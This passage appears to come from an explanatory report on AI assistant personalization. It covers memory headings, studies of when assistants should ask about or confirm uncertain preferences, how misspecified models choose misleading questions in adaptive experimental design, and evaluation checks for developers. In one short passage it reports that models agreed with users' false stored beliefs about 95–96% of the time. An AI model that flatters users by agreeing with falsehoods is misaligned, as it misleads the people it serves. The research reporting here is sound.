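Flexible headings reduced the influence of irrelevant memories in all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, without losing useful ones. Filtering by similarity reduced that influence much more but also discarded most of the useful memories. Headings worked best when each memory clearly belonged to one part of the user's life. Each request included at most 16 memories, so the results may differ for an assistant with hundreds.

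Relevance checks address only one kind of misspecification, a wrong assumption about where a preference applies. They don't detect preferences that are false or out of date, and they may not reduce flattery. On another 200 requests, where the user's stored beliefs could lead the model to agree with something false, the model agreed about 96% of the time with a plain list and 95% with headings.

### Asking, confirming and hedging

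An assistant often can't tell whether a preference applies. Suppose it remembers that a user likes level 8, but there is only a 40% chance that this holds for the current request, and otherwise the user wants level 5. Acting on the preference has an expected loss of 5.4, and ignoring it has an expected loss of 3.6. The best compromise is to answer at 6.2, with an expected loss of 2.16. If the user would give a clear answer, asking is better still as long as the loss from interrupting them is less than 2.16.

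In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied which of these approaches people prefer. They distinguish preferences that are established, uncertain or revised. In their example, a user first states a taste for savory dishes. Later she talks about trying bakeries in her area, which makes the preference uncertain, and in the end she says that she now likes a sweet treat. For each of 500 conversations in five languages, three annotators chose among responses that used different strategies. The last row of the table shows how often eight language models responded mainly by acting on the old preference.

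| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: act on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Annotators: ask an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Annotators: confirm that it still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Annotators: offer several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Annotators: acknowledge a change | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| Models: act on the preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

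When a preference was uncertain, annotators were almost evenly divided over whether the assistant should ask, confirm or offer options, but few wanted it to go ahead without doing any of these. However, the annotators judged conversations written by language models, so none of them had to answer an unwanted question about their own plans.

Given two suitable and two unsuitable responses for a user with an uncertain preference, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time. But when they wrote their own responses, only 37% used a suitable strategy. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62%. Part of the gap depends on the scoring, because many responses acted on the preference and then added a question at the end. If a response counts as suitable when any part of it is, the models' average rises to about half.

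Better prompts made little difference. Instructions on when to use each strategy raised the share of suitable responses by 3.0 percentage points for uncertain preferences and 3.5 for revised ones, but lowered it by 0.8 for established ones. Worked examples raised the share by 3.5 points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 for revised ones, but lowered it by 3.4 for established ones. The models seemed to become more cautious overall instead of adapting to the situation. Even a summary that correctly labeled each preference as established, uncertain or revised changed the results by less than one point.

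Telling a model which strategy to use raised the share of suitable responses for uncertain preferences from 37% to 93%, and a simulated user accepted 59% of responses instead of 44%. Picking the best of five ordinary drafts hardly helped, presumably because all five tended to use the same strategy. A developer might therefore do better to choose the strategy in a separate step before the model writes its response.

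Training also helped. Dey and colleagues trained four small models by reinforcement learning, which raised the share of suitable responses across all three kinds of preference from 48% to 55.5%. Adding a reward based on the models' internal activity raised it to 65.5%. A simple classifier used this activity to predict which strategy the model was about to use, and the reward was higher when the classifier's probabilities matched the annotators' choices for that kind of preference. Even with this reward, the simulated users accepted only 48% of the responses, up from 43.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

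Asking the user can correct both estimation error and a misunderstanding of what the user wants now. But the assistant has to notice that it is unsure, and one with a misspecified model may treat a false preference as established and not ask. Even a truthful answer can make the assistant's estimates worse if it misreads the other evidence it combines with that answer, as in Kornemann's examples.

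### When a wrong model chooses the questions

A wrong preference model can also lead an assistant to ask the wrong questions. One standard method chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. The assistant calculates this average using its own model, so a question may look informative only because the model is wrong.

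Suppose a user wants level 2 for completely familiar topics, where a reminder is enough, and for completely new ones, where they just want the gist. In between, their ideal level rises smoothly to a peak of 8. The assistant assumes that the ideal level changes linearly with familiarity, so the most informative questions seem to be about the two extremes, since two distant points determine a line best. Both answers are 2, so the assistant concludes that the user always wants level 2.

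If all degrees of familiarity are equally common, the average loss is 19.2, compared with 4.2 for the default. If the assistant had asked about topics at random, it would have settled on level 6, for a loss of 3.2. The assistant wrongly assumes a straight line in both cases, but random questions give it a representative sample of what the user wants.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) found this effect in simulations. A program tried to learn simulated people's attitudes to risk by asking whether they would accept gambles. It assumed that they followed expected utility theory, the classical model of rational choice. When they did, the program learned faster by choosing the most informative of 200 gambles each time than by choosing at random, and both methods ended up about equally accurate.

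In other simulations, people followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes real choices under risk. The questions the program chose then led to worse predictions than random ones, even after 100 questions. The harm was generally greater when the model was further from the truth. It was smaller when the program assumed that choices were noisier than they really were, which has an effect similar to tempering. Sloman and colleagues also suggest mixing in some exploratory questions.

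Callahan and Catanach show more generally that the experiments a wrong model ranks as most informative can amplify its bias and lead to confident but incorrect conclusions. They recommend a measure from *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) that counts information as lost when it moves beliefs away from the truth. To use it, a developer has to specify how the model might be wrong. The 2023 paper also proposes choosing experiments that are likely to reveal a flaw in the model. In the example above, asking about a half-familiar topic would do this, because the answer of 8 wouldn't fit the line.

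Other proposals change how the program values each question. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) scores an experiment by its worst-case value over a set of possible departures from the model. The method in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a different measure of fit. In the paper's tests, the method tended to do better than the standard one when the model was wrong, and did about as well when the model was right.

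### Checks a developer can run

The most direct way to check whether personalization helps is to use the default response in some randomly chosen conversations and compare the outcomes. The default should be the best single response the developer can find. The developer should choose settings such as λ on one set of conversations and measure the gain on another, because the setting that scores best on the first set usually does so partly by chance. Users should judge the responses without knowing which are personalized. The reward model that chose the responses shouldn't judge them, because it would repeat its mistakes. Permanently keeping a small share of conversations on the default would also show whether the gain fades as users change.

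A developer can **estimate the calibration slope** to learn whether a different personalization strength would be better. An overall comparison shows only whether the current strength helps. For level of detail, the developer could show a sample of users several versions of an answer, ask which was most useful, and compare their choices with the assistant's predictions. If the slope is below 1/2, acting fully on the predictions does worse than the default.

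Estimating the slope takes a fairly large sample. Suppose the predicted deviations have a standard deviation of 2, and users' choices scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 3. With 200 users, an estimated slope of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.8, so full personalization could help or harm. It takes about 860 users to put the whole interval above 1/2. The developer should also estimate separate slopes for users with short and long histories, because a single slope could hide that only long histories are useful.

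**Swapping profiles between users** shows whether their content matters. In UXBench Pro, Hong and colleagues scrambled the profiles that their judge saw, and a developer can do the same with the ones the assistant uses. Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of responses without a profile, 58% with their own and 50% with a stranger's. The assistant is learning something useful from the profile, since it does 8 points better with the user's own than with a stranger's. But it still does worse than with no profile, so the developer should change how the assistant uses profiles before collecting more data.

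A stranger's profile also contains information that is wrong about the user, which does harm of its own. An empty profile with the same instructions would show how much of the damage comes from telling the assistant to personalize. To protect privacy, the swapped profiles should be invented or come from people who have agreed to the test.

The developer should repeat the comparison for different situations and different groups of users, including those with unusual preferences. For the desk-and-phone user, answers at 6.8 beat the default on average, and the large losses on the phone would show up only in results broken down by device. The developer should also choose the groups and situations before looking at the results, and report a margin of error for each. Where the data can't rule out serious harm, the developer can keep the default for that group or situation until there is more evidence.
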